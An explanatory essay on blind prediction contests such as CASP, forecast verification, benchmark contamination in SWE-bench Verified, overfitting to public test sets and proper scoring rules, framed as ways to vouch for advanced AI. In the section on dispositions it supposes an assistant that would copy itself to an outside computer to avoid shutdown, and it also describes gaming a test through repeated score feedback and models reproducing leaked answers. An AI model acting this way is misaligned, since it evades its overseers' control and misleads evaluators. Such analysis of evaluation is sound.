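# Blind prediction contests and forecast verification as ways to vouch for superhuman AI models

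## How a model can be checked by people who cannot match it

In a blind prediction contest, contestants submit predictions before they can know the answers, and people who did not compete later score the predictions against those answers. Weather services use a related practice called forecast verification, comparing their forecasts with the weather that followed. Both practices predate today's machine-learning models, and people now use both to judge models that no human expert can match. It is harder to say whether anything similar could vouch for how an AI system will behave, as opposed to how accurately it predicts.

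AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, is the best-known model to have earned trust this way. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. That shape is essential to the protein's function and expensive to measure in a laboratory. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Drug companies now help pay for OpenFold, an open project to replicate it, because they do not want to depend on Google. AlphaFold's public database recently gained almost two million predicted structures of protein complexes (several proteins bound together), according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

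No biologist who uses these predicted protein structures has followed the calculations that produced them from amino acid sequences. Forecasters are in much the same position with the weather models they consult.

### Why nobody has to follow the computation

Philosophers call such a computation opaque. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from Paul Humphreys's definition of the term and distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps behind a result. The steps may happen too fast for anyone to follow, or they may all be recorded but take longer to check than any human has.

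A model can be hard to explain even when nothing about it is secret. A deep neural network is a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on data. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that such a network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense. Its owner can read every number and run the network at will, and still be unable to give a useful explanation of why a particular input produced a particular output.

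Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering, and that the makers of well-built modular software can find and correct errors piece by piece. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering itself involves deliberately hiding detail from the programmer. The objection is even weaker for neural networks, because their parameters come from training rather than from an engineer.

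Durán and Formanek argue that if inspection cannot establish that a computation is reliable, procedures outside the computation have to. They call this position computational reliabilism and name four sources of support: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) concludes from this position that a person can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings. However, Durán and Formanek were writing about computer simulations, which usually rest on equations that scientists already trust. They extend the argument to other uses of computers only where the right methods for establishing reliability exist. A neural network often has no trusted equations behind it, so the case for its reliability has to depend more on its track record.

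People who cannot match a model can still judge it by its track record, because checking a prediction only requires knowing the correct answer. A crystallographer who has measured a protein's shape can lay a predicted shape over the measured one and compute how far apart the atoms lie. She doesn't need to know how the prediction was made or be able to predict a shape herself. Similarly, anyone with a thermometer can check yesterday's forecast of today's temperature.

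A predicted protein shape doesn't contain the information needed to check it, unlike a completed sudoku or a mathematical proof. The checker has to get the correct shape from another source, and if nobody can supply it, this kind of check is impossible.

That independent answer is called the *ground truth*. It comes from a source other than the model, and judges score the prediction against it. For a forecast of rain in Oslo on Friday, the ground truth is the amount of rain in the gauge there on Friday night. Ground truth also has errors. *Forecast verification*, an online guide from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), says that verifiers mostly ignore errors in the observations, which is defensible when those errors are much smaller than the forecast's.

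That condition can fail when the model is very good. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that for most single proteins, the computed and measured shapes probably agree as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Experimenters can sometimes use the computed shape to correct minor mistakes in their first structures. When agreement is this close, the score can't be used to distinguish an excellent model from a slightly better one, though a bad model will still score poorly.

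### The protein contest and the weather services

AlphaFold was tested in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest that has taken place every two years since 1994. Gu and Bourne's textbook traces it to the early 1990s, when prediction methods were multiplying and the biologists who used them had begun to worry about over-optimistic claims. John Moult, who still chairs CASP, proposed a blind experiment as the only objective test. Until then, researchers had typically tested their methods on structures that had already been published. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, this practice can bias their predictions towards the known results even when they take care.

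*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how a CASP round works. Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures that they have not yet made public. The organisers release only the sequences, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures and rank the groups. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count over 128,000 submissions on 101 targets in the 2024 round, from 110 groups in 22 countries. For much of CASP's history, groups that applied human judgement to each protein did better than automatic servers, but in 2024 a server had the best record on individual proteins.

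A *blind prediction* is fixed before the predictor could know the answer, such as a structure that a CASP group predicts in June and a laboratory publishes in September. *Held-out data* are answers that already exist but are kept from the model and its makers until scoring, such as a finished structure in a crystallographer's unpublished files. Some CASP targets are held-out data, while for others the laboratory is still determining the structure when predictors receive the sequence.

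Weather forecasters rarely need to hide the answers, because tomorrow's weather hasn't happened yet. They also get new answers every day, while CASP has to collect its hundred or so over a summer. But they have no common way of scoring forecasts by default, so the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, has set detailed procedures for a standard set of scores. Forecast centres exchange these scores through a lead centre, a role the WMO gave to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in 2011, according to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*. WMO's *Forecast Verifications* adds that lead centres maintain websites with the results, so that users of the forecasts see them in a consistent form. A centre that chose its own score and its own observations could make its forecasts look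 much better than they are, and the common procedures remove much of that freedom.

A raw score means little without a comparison. A *baseline* is a simple reference forecast that a model must beat to show skill, such as the long-term average for the date, or the guess that tomorrow will be like today. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* gives the classic example. John Finley, a lieutenant in the US Army Signal Corps, began routine tornado forecasts in 1884 and issued 2,803, of which 100 called for tornadoes. He claimed that between 95.6 and 98.6 percent were right. He would have been right 98.2 percent of the time if he had always forecast "no tornadoes".

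### What a scored record can vouch for

Besides a ranking, people who did not build a model want *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system has a stated property. A drug company has it when it adopts a structure predictor because CASP's independent assessors found the predictor accurate on proteins like the company's own. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* uses the word for the process of producing that confidence by measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. It notes that the term came from accountancy.

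Where a failure could kill people, engineers often must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, an operator might argue that a reactor is safe to run at a given power, using pressure tests and an analysis of what happens if a pump fails as evidence. The British nuclear industry was the first to introduce safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

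*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models and divides the definition of a safety case into argument, evidence, objectives and scope. The objective has to be an outcome. "We tested the system with state-of-the-art techniques" doesn't qualify, because it describes a process and doesn't establish whether the system is safe enough. A good score in a blind test can therefore serve as evidence in a safety case, but someone still has to argue that the score is relevant to the danger in question, and under which operating conditions.

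Much depends here on keeping two claims apart: "its predictions are accurate on cases like these" and "it would not do X".

A claim that a model is accurate on cases like these concerns how often, and by how much, it errs across a class of cases, so individual errors don't refute it. A sample of scored cases is statistical evidence for the claim, provided that new cases resemble the sample. In the 2024 CASP round, the accuracy of predicted shapes for single proteins was close to the limit of measurement, but almost all predictions for RNA (the molecule that, among other jobs, carries genetic instructions within cells) were poor when no related structure was available as a template. Anyone who had judged the RNA predictions by the protein results would have been badly wrong, and only a separate test on RNA could show this.

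"It would not do X" is a claim about a *disposition*, meaning what a system would do under given conditions, including conditions that have not occurred. An AI assistant that would copy itself to an outside computer if it learned of a plan to shut it down has that disposition even if it never learns of one. One contrary case refutes the claim that an assistant would not do this, but even a thousand harmless cases may leave it unproved if the relevant conditions never arose. Similarly, ten years of excellent scores would not entitle a weather service to promise that its model would never miss a hurricane.

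CASP and the weather services certify a model's accuracy on cases like the ones they test. They have no procedure for certifying what a model would never do, and their existing procedure is hard to apply to a model's dispositions, mainly because nobody has answers to check against for conditions that have not occurred.

### The steps of a blind check

Stripped of its subject matter, the procedure has seven steps.

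1. State the claim. It has to say what the model predicts and for which class of cases, precisely enough that the model could fail. CASP announces its categories before each round. For 2026 CASP (2026) added immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, because deep learning (the neural-network technique behind AlphaFold) had done badly on them.

2. Secure answers that neither the model nor its makers have seen. In the call for its 2020 round, CASP described its success as completely dependent on the laboratories that provide targets. Forecasters can simply wait.

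3. Seal the predictions. The predictor hands them to somebody else before the answer is out and cannot revise them afterwards. In the blind test that *How to evaluate performance of prediction methods?* describes, the developers run their systems without knowing the correct result, and the assessors have it.

4. Choose the score and the baseline. This should happen before anyone sees the answers, since almost any model will look good on some measure if its friends can pick the measure later. CASP is looser on this point than one might expect. Its assessors may add new metrics of their own, though where possible they also apply the previous round's criteria, so that readers can see what difference a change made.

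5. Appoint independent judges. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, estimated what happens without them. They looked at methods for cleaning up the data from one type of genetic chip. In the papers that introduced a new method, it outranked the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7 percent. In later studies by people with no evident stake in either, the same new methods won 64.3 percent of the time. The survey was small, and Buchka and colleagues offer it as an illustration, but the gap is large. CASP bars its assessors from competing in the parts that they judge. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes the contest as double blind, because the assessors do not know whose prediction they are looking at either.

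6. Publish every result, the bad ones included. CASP posts all predictions and all numerical evaluations on its website. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, announced several first places for a Chinese team at the 2026 round in Rome. Their information came from the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, which was part of the winning team. With the full results in public, a reader can look up how that team and its rivals did and need not take the centre's word.

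7. Decide what the record supports. JWGFVR advises verifiers to put error bounds on their scores, above all for rare events, where the sample is usually small. It also warns that pooling many forecasts can bias a score towards the commonest conditions, such as days without severe weather. The same caution applies to proteins: for molecules that switch between several shapes, Kryshtafovych and colleagues had so few targets in 2024 that they drew only limited conclusions.

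## Keeping the answers sealed and the judges independent

Securing the answers, sealing the predictions and appointing the judges all depend on people keeping their promises. CASP has had three decades to learn which promises people break, and many of its rules seem to have been written in response.

### One target, from laboratory to verdict

A laboratory can offer CASP a structure through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures. The laboratory supplies the sequence and its expected publication date. Under CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, at least four weeks must pass between the offer and any publication. The delay is longer for structures offered through the PDB, currently eight weeks. Until the prediction window closes, the laboratory must not post a preprint, put a picture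 of the structure on a web page or describe it in a conference abstract. CASP replies within three days to say whether it will use the target.

A laboratory that delays publication risks a rival publishing first. In return for the delay, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in the journal issue that reports the round. It has obtained 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds.

In its call for targets for the 2026 round, CASP gave a rule of thumb that a target is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of the program, can already produce a high-quality structure for it. This saves everyone effort, but the targets are then not a random sample of proteins, and average scores will probably understate how well current programs do on an ordinary protein. The comparison with rival programs may also be unfair to AlphaFold 3, because CASP asked for the cases on which it does poorly.

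CASP publishes each target's sequence at about 9.30 a.m. Pacific time on a working day. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers usually have 72 hours to return a predicted structure, and groups that apply human judgement usually have two weeks. Each team may send up to five structures per target, due before 9 a.m. on the closing day.

In 2026 CASP first released each protein target without saying how many copies of each chain the complex contains, then released the complexes again with that number. CASP's *Message Board* (2024) explains that CASP piloted this in 2024 to imitate real work, in which a biologist may have only the sequence. In 2026, three days after the second release, a team called MassiveFold shared a large set of AlphaFold-based structures with all the predictors, so that groups with little computing power could start from them too.

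The Prediction Center, CASP's data office at the University of California, Davis, collects the predictions. In the 2006 round, it issued an accession number for each one it accepted. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes this number as the record that a particular group had made a prediction on a particular target. Such a receipt prevents the group from swapping its prediction later and the organisers from quietly losing it.

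The laboratory has to deliver the measured coordinates by 1 September. The Prediction Center then computes standard distance scores for the predictions. The assessors get these scores and the structures, and don't rely on the scores alone. In 2006 the assessors of proteins without a usable template found the main score good for drawing up a shortlist, but they had to inspect the structures by eye to settle the final order. They did not learn which team made which prediction until they had presented their findings to the other assessors and the organisers.

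CASP posts the results on its website just before a conference at the end of the year, and the assessors and the more successful teams write them up for the journal. In 2026 the prediction season was over by 11 September, and the results came out at the end of November.

| Stage | Laboratory | Organisers | Predictors | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and hold | The structure, or the data to work it out | The sequence and the planned publication date | Nothing | Nothing |
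| Prediction window | The structure, if the work is finished | The sequence and all predictions so far | The sequence, and later the number of chains | The sequence |
| Assessment | The structure | Structures, predictions and team names | Their own predictions, and the structure once it is public | Structures and predictions, without team names |
| Conference | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

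During the assessment, only the organisers hold the answers, the predictions and the names at once. Moult and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving the judgement to outsiders, so that the organisers' own biases stay out of the result.

CASP lost 11 targets in 2004 because their structures became public too early. For the 2006 contest, the Prediction Center used software to monitor public releases, cut the time human groups had to submit predictions to about three weeks, and relied on the PDB to hold structures back for a fixed period. It cancelled only four of 104 targets because of leaks that year, as Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007) report in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction center*.

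The organisers also found a way to keep a target in the contest when its structure leaked late. For the hardest proteins, they set an early deadline that they encouraged everyone to meet, and a final deadline some weeks later for methods that needed more computing time. If the structure came out between the two dates, they could still score the predictions that had arrived by the early one. They had to do this once in 2006, for target T0295.

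Software of this kind can only catch public releases. If a crystallographer emails a picture of a structure to a friend who is a predictor, the procedure won't detect it, and CASP has to trust that this is rare. The number of targets somewhat limits the effect of a leak, since one leaked structure might win a group one target out of dozens, while a high rank requires good predictions on most of them.

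### Withheld, unmeasured and future answers

Organisers can use answers that someone is withholding, answers that nobody has measured yet, or answers that do not exist yet, and each kind leaks in a different way.

*Towards crystal structure prediction of complex organic compounds* describes a test in which groups predicted how small organic molecules pack into crystals. The CCDC, a crystallography data centre in Cambridge, held the measured structures throughout, and participants received them three days after the deadline of 20 August 2010. Having a third party keep the answers makes it harder for the laboratories or the predictors to cheat. But the published results cover the 14 groups that agreed to publication, so a group that did badly could have kept its results out by refusing, which CASP does not allow.

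Companies can be good sources of withheld answers because they already have reasons to keep their results secret. For the 2024 round, pharmaceutical companies supplied CASP with four sets of drug-like molecules bound to proteins. One set had more than 200 molecules for the same protein. CASP planned to leave these open for predictions from early May until sometime in July, much longer than it allows for an ordinary target.

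A structure that nobody has measured cannot leak, but somebody might measure it during the prediction window. The window therefore has to be shorter when measurement is faster. CASP planned a shorter window for RNA in 2026 because laboratories can now obtain some RNA structures very quickly. Using unmeasured structures also carries the risk that they won't be solved in time, which is how CASP lost some of its early targets. By 2006 most targets came from large centres that had already finished the work, so almost none were lost this way.

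Nobody has a record of tomorrow's weather, so the only way to cheat in a weather forecasting contest is to submit late. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a contest for forecasts several weeks ahead, has nevertheless let teams that miss a submission for technical reasons send it by email, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026). The summary gives no time limit for these emails. An extra day probably does little to improve a forecast for three weeks ahead, but the contest displays everyone's forecasts soon after the submission window closes, so a late team could in principle look at its rivals' forecasts first.

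All of these answers are also open to a kind of leak that secrecy can't prevent, because the model may have trained on something very similar to the answer. Proteins with a common ancestor usually fold in similar ways, and the PDB contains many related proteins. Moult and colleagues noted in 2007 that when a target's sequence is very similar to that of a protein with a known structure, a prediction that uses the known structure as a template can rival a measured structure. Similarly, a forecaster who knows today's temperature in Oslo already knows a good deal about tomorrow's.

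Whether training on relatives of the test proteins counts as cheating depends on the claim. It is fair if a drug company wants to know whether a program works on proteins like the ones already in the archive, but it makes the evidence look better than it is if somebody claims that the program can predict the shape of any protein. For 2026, CASP asked specifically for immune complexes and RNA structures without known relatives.

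Organisers can also use the known structures of related proteins, called templates, as a baseline. In 2006 the Prediction Center compared each prediction with the best available templates to see what the predictor had added. For most targets with a template, the best prediction was more accurate than the single closest known structure, though usually by a small margin. Seven of these best predictions beat that structure by more than about 10 percent on CASP's main score, compared with four in 2004 and none in 2002. These comparisons are more informative than the raw scores, which anyone could have raised by copying the structure of a close relative.

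### What happens to a fixed test set

AI developers mostly test their systems on fixed sets of questions that anyone can download. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, was for some time a standard test of how well AI models do a programmer's work. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it has 500 problems, each taken from a bug report or request for one of 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model has to write a working fix, which automatic tests accept or reject.

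These were real problems in public projects, so the real fixes were public too. For any model trained on GitHub after a fix appeared, the answer was neither sealed nor held out.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. It audited the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the total, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct fixes. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026), the tests in 35.5 percent of the audited problems required specific function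 names that the problem statement never gave, and those in 18.8 percent checked for unrelated features.

The ground truth was therefore wrong for about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 percent, and the best score was already 80.9 percent. To score much higher, a model would have to guess the missing function names or remember them from training.

The models may have remembered some of the answers. According to Whale Alert, the audit found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Google's Gemini could all reproduce exact fixes. This shows that some answers had leaked into training, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added to each model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, now rates the test "Flawed".

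In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI built from more varied projects with restrictive licences. Models that had scored about 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23 percent on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The drop may have happened because memorised answers no longer helped, because the new problems are harder, or both, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. The public part of the new test is also as exposed to future training runs as the old test was.

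### Using the same test many times

A test can stop working even if nobody ever sees an answer, because people choose what to report after they see the scores.

Suppose 1,000 entrants each answer 100 yes/no questions by flipping a coin. They should get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The best score should be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, or about 66. If the organisers announce only the winner, readers see a score of 66 percent on a test where guessing gives 50, even though the same winner should get about 50 on 100 new questions.

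One entrant who submits 1,000 times is in the same position, and he can do far better if he sees his score each time. He throws away every answer sheet that scored 50 or less, which leaves about 460 sheets that are right on about 54 percent of the questions. He then answers each question with the majority vote of those sheets and gets about 97 percent right. He does this using only the scores, without knowing anything about the subject or seeing any of the answers.

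Few developers do this on purpose. More often, a team trains twenty variants of a model, runs them all on the public test and publishes the best score. If a model solves 80 percent of 500 problems, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the twenty variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about three points too high on average. Variants of the same model tend to fail on the same problems, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it could still matter because companies often announce improvements of a few points.

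Asking more questions helps, because with 10,000 questions instead of 100, the luckiest of the 1,000 coin-flippers should get only about 51.6 percent right. But the other remedies take less work than writing thousands of new questions.

Organisers can limit feedback by capping the number of submissions, rounding the scores, or reporting a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. CASP is stricter and gives entrants no scores while a target is open. However, it allows them five attempts per target, and the best of five equally good attempts would be expected to score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. CASP therefore concentrates its assessment on the one structure that each group has marked as its first choice.

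The other safeguard is to use fresh questions, as CASP and the weather services do, because entrants can't adapt to a test that didn't exist when they built their models.

Even with fresh questions, a group can win a single round by luck. Partway through the 2026 season, 99 groups had sent in structures of single proteins, according to CASP (2026). If all of them were equally good and their errors were independent, the top group would still be expected to finish about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Groups can also win many different rankings. Mao and Yang listed about ten first places for the Chinese team in 2026, with separate rankings by type of target, by stage and, in one case, among servers only. A group that comes first in one ranking out of dozens may just have been lucky. Luck is a poor explanation for a team that leads in several categories, although rankings that use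 the same predictions should not count as separate evidence. In both cases, the team's results in the next round are a better test of its skill.

A developer can also keep the questions private. Whale Alert reports that OpenAI plans to rely more on privately written tests to avoid leaks. This deals with contamination, but it makes the company both the examiner and one of the candidates. Private questions don't fully work for an outside examiner either, because anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the questions through the company's own computers.

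### Who may judge

People who can judge structure predictions but have no connection to those who make them are hard to find, so CASP divides the contest into categories and recruits a separate team of assessors for each. Assessors may not compete in the parts they assess, but they could apparently enter others, so someone who judges RNA could still enter the protein categories. Participants may not contact the assessors directly and must send questions to a common email address.

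The assessors' freedom to add their own metrics has sometimes been very useful. In 2006 Randy Read, who judged the high-accuracy category, tested whether the predictions were good enough to help crystallographers solve a structure from their X-ray data. A distance score can't measure this practical value directly. Torsten Schwede added a score for hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help hold a protein in shape. He also found a new way to compare the predictions with the best single template, which showed that many of them were better than people had realised.

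The freedom is also dangerous, because a new metric can change which groups look good. In the same round, CASP changed how it scored predictions of which parts of a chain touch each other, and Moult and colleagues acknowledge that this affected how useful the methods appeared to be. Scoring by the previous round's criteria as well lets readers see if a group ranks first under the new score but tenth under the old one, and ask why.

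Hiding the names also helps here, because an assessor who doesn't know which predictions belong to a friend can't easily design a score that favours that friend. The protection is probably imperfect, since a specialist might recognise a well-known program from patterns in its predictions.

### When organisers, funders and entrants overlap

Structure prediction is a small field, and the same people turn up in different roles. Schwede, an assessor in 2006, is now one of CASP's five organisers, and Janani Durairaj, one of the 2026 assessors, works at his university, Basel. Neither fact breaks a rule or suggests misconduct. The judges are independent in that they don't compete in what they judge, but they may know or work with other people involved.

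Funding is a more serious concern. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) long funded the Prediction Center, including $638,990 in fiscal year 2023. According to the grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the project period ended on 31 May 2025. Google DeepMind, the contest's most famous entrant, has reportedly made a gift to CASP.

A donor in this position has little power over the answers, because they come from laboratories it doesn't control, and it can't revise a prediction after the deadline. In the 2026 round, CASP sought out structures that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong, which is the opposite of the easier categories or more flattering scores a donor might hope for. Anyone who suspects favouritism can also check the published results.

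These safeguards don't protect CASP against losing its funding. Organisers who need one company's support for the next round have a reason not to annoy it, whatever the rules for assessors are. Several smaller donors would be safer than one large one, and a public grant would be safer still.

Google DeepMind also has a link to CASP's scientific advisory board, which lists John Jumper, co-creator of AlphaFold 2, as affiliated with the company. However, he announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic, and DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*. The board also includes David Baker of the University of Washington, whose laboratory has built rival software, so DeepMind was never the only developer with a voice there. The board's role is advisory, and judging is left to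 the assessors.

Entrants also have some reason to want honest judges. John Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind picked protein structure because it could find out clearly whether it had succeeded, and "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". A company that rigged the contest would not learn whether it had succeeded. This incentive weakens once a company has its answer and mainly wants publicity.

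ECMWF's conflict is more direct. It organises the AI Weather Quest and also develops forecasting systems, including machine-learning ones. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the contest scores everything except tropical storms against the first release of ERA5, ECMWF's own reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model). If an ECMWF entry made some of the same errors as ERA5, the score would count them as accuracy. Other teams' entries could benefit in the same way if they were trained on ERA5.

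ECMWF offsets this mainly by making its work easy to repeat. It fixes and publishes the scoring formulas, lets participants download the evaluation code, and releases the submitted forecasts at the end of each competition period. Its leaderboards also show results for conventional physics-based models, without ranking them. The advisory board includes outside members from the WMO, the Swiss weather service and Microsoft. In January 2026 they asked for a warning on the leaderboards that no single score can fully describe a model's performance.

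A sceptic could use open code and data to find an arithmetic error or a changed rule, but not a bias in the reanalysis, because everyone who reran the code on the same data would get the same biased result. Finding that bias requires scoring the forecasts against different observations. ECMWF does compare forecasts with other data sets, such as the rainfall products IMERG and MSWEP, but these comparisons don't affect the ranking.

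## Choosing a score that rewards honest forecasts

Even with sealed answers and independent judges, a contest can fail if forecasters score better by reporting something they don't believe. Weather forecasters already had this problem in 1950. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that a forecaster often had to choose between ignoring the scoring system and tailoring his forecasts to it. He added that it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather.

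Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, had a solution for forecasts stated as probabilities. (CASP's main score, GDT_TS, grades a predicted shape and involves no probability.)

### Why honesty minimises the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster states a probability r that it will rain tomorrow. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error (r − x)², averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

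If the forecaster really believes that the chance of rain is p, the score she expects from reporting r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the last term, because it doesn't contain r. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so she expects the best score when she reports exactly what she believes.

If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 probability, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives her 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. Exaggerating worsens her expected score by 0.09.

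The absolute error, |r − x|, instead rewards exaggeration. Her expected error is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls as r rises. An honest report of 0.7 gives 0.42 and a report of 1 gives 0.30, so she should claim to be certain. Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome creates the same incentive, because for a yes/no event that probability equals 1 − |r − x|.

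A score with the property that Brier wanted is called a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports the probabilities P when the outcome follows the probabilities Q. If lower scores are better, the rule is proper when S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if P = Q, so that any dishonest report does worse on average. Counting how often the outcome that the forecaster rated most likely happened is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.7 gets the same count whether she reports 0.51, 0.7 or 1.

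There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and Gneiting and Raftery describe how to build them, using results by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. Each rule starts with a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards everywhere, like a hanging chain. A forecaster who reports r is scored using the straight line that touches the curve at r. Her score is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, her expected score is the line's height at p. The line lies below the curve except where it touches, so her expected score is highest when she reports p. The curve r² − r produces the Brier score with its sign reversed.

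Proper scores can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7, for which one forecaster says 0.9 and another says 0.51. On average the Brier score favours 0.51, but the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, favours 0.9. Organisers therefore have to fix the score in advance, even when all the scores under consideration are proper.

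### Scores for quantities and ordered categories

Forecasting whether it will rain is the simplest case. Forecasters also predict amounts, temperatures and categories such as "much warmer than usual", which require other proper scores.

| Score | Penalty for one forecast | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | Σ (probability of category − 1 if it occurred, else 0)² | Yes/no events and categories without an order |
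| Logarithmic | −log (probability or density given to what happened) | Cases where only the probability of the actual outcome should count |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz | Quantities such as temperature or rainfall |
| Ranked probability score (RPS) | Σ (cumulative forecast − cumulative outcome)² | Categories with an order |

The logarithmic score heavily penalizes false certainty. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 70 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.36, one who gave it 1 percent gets 4.6, and one who called it impossible gets an infinite penalty that later successes cannot offset. The score also gives no credit for near misses, such as putting most of the probability on 19 °C when the thermometer shows 20 °C. Gneiting and Raftery describe another problem from a 2005 forecasting challenge in Southampton. When the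 true answers can take only certain values, entrants can improve their scores by putting artificial spikes of probability density on those values.

The CRPS does give credit for near misses. In its formula, y is the measured value and F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the measured value was z or less and 0 otherwise. The integral in effect adds up Brier scores for every possible threshold. The same score can also be written as

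CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose a weather model gives three equally likely temperatures, 10, 12 and 14 °C, and the measurement is 13 °C. The draws miss by 1.67 degrees on average and differ from each other by 1.78 degrees on average, so the CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 degrees. A single forecast of 12 °C would score 1 degree, since for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error. People can thus compare a probabilistic model with a conventional one on the same scale.

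A set of possible outcomes like these three temperatures is called an ensemble. When one model's ensemble is much larger than another's, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, recommend fair scores, which are versions adjusted for the difference in size.

The absolute error failed for the chance of rain, but it is a sound score here because the forecaster has to state her median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. If x can only be 0 or 1 and she gives 1 a probability of 0.7, her median is 1, which is why the absolute error rewarded her for reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

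ECMWF's AI Weather Quest uses the ranked probability score. Teams divide the possible temperatures for a place and week into fifths (quintiles), based on 20 years of past weather, and state a probability for each. Suppose a team gives the quintiles, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the week's temperature falls in the warmest quintile. The scorer first adds up the probabilities from the cold end.

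| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, cumulative | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Climatology, cumulative | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Outcome, cumulative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The forecast's score is 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.45² + 0.70² = 0.765. The baseline is climatology, the long-term record for the time of year, which by definition gives each fifth a probability of 0.2. Its score is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.2.

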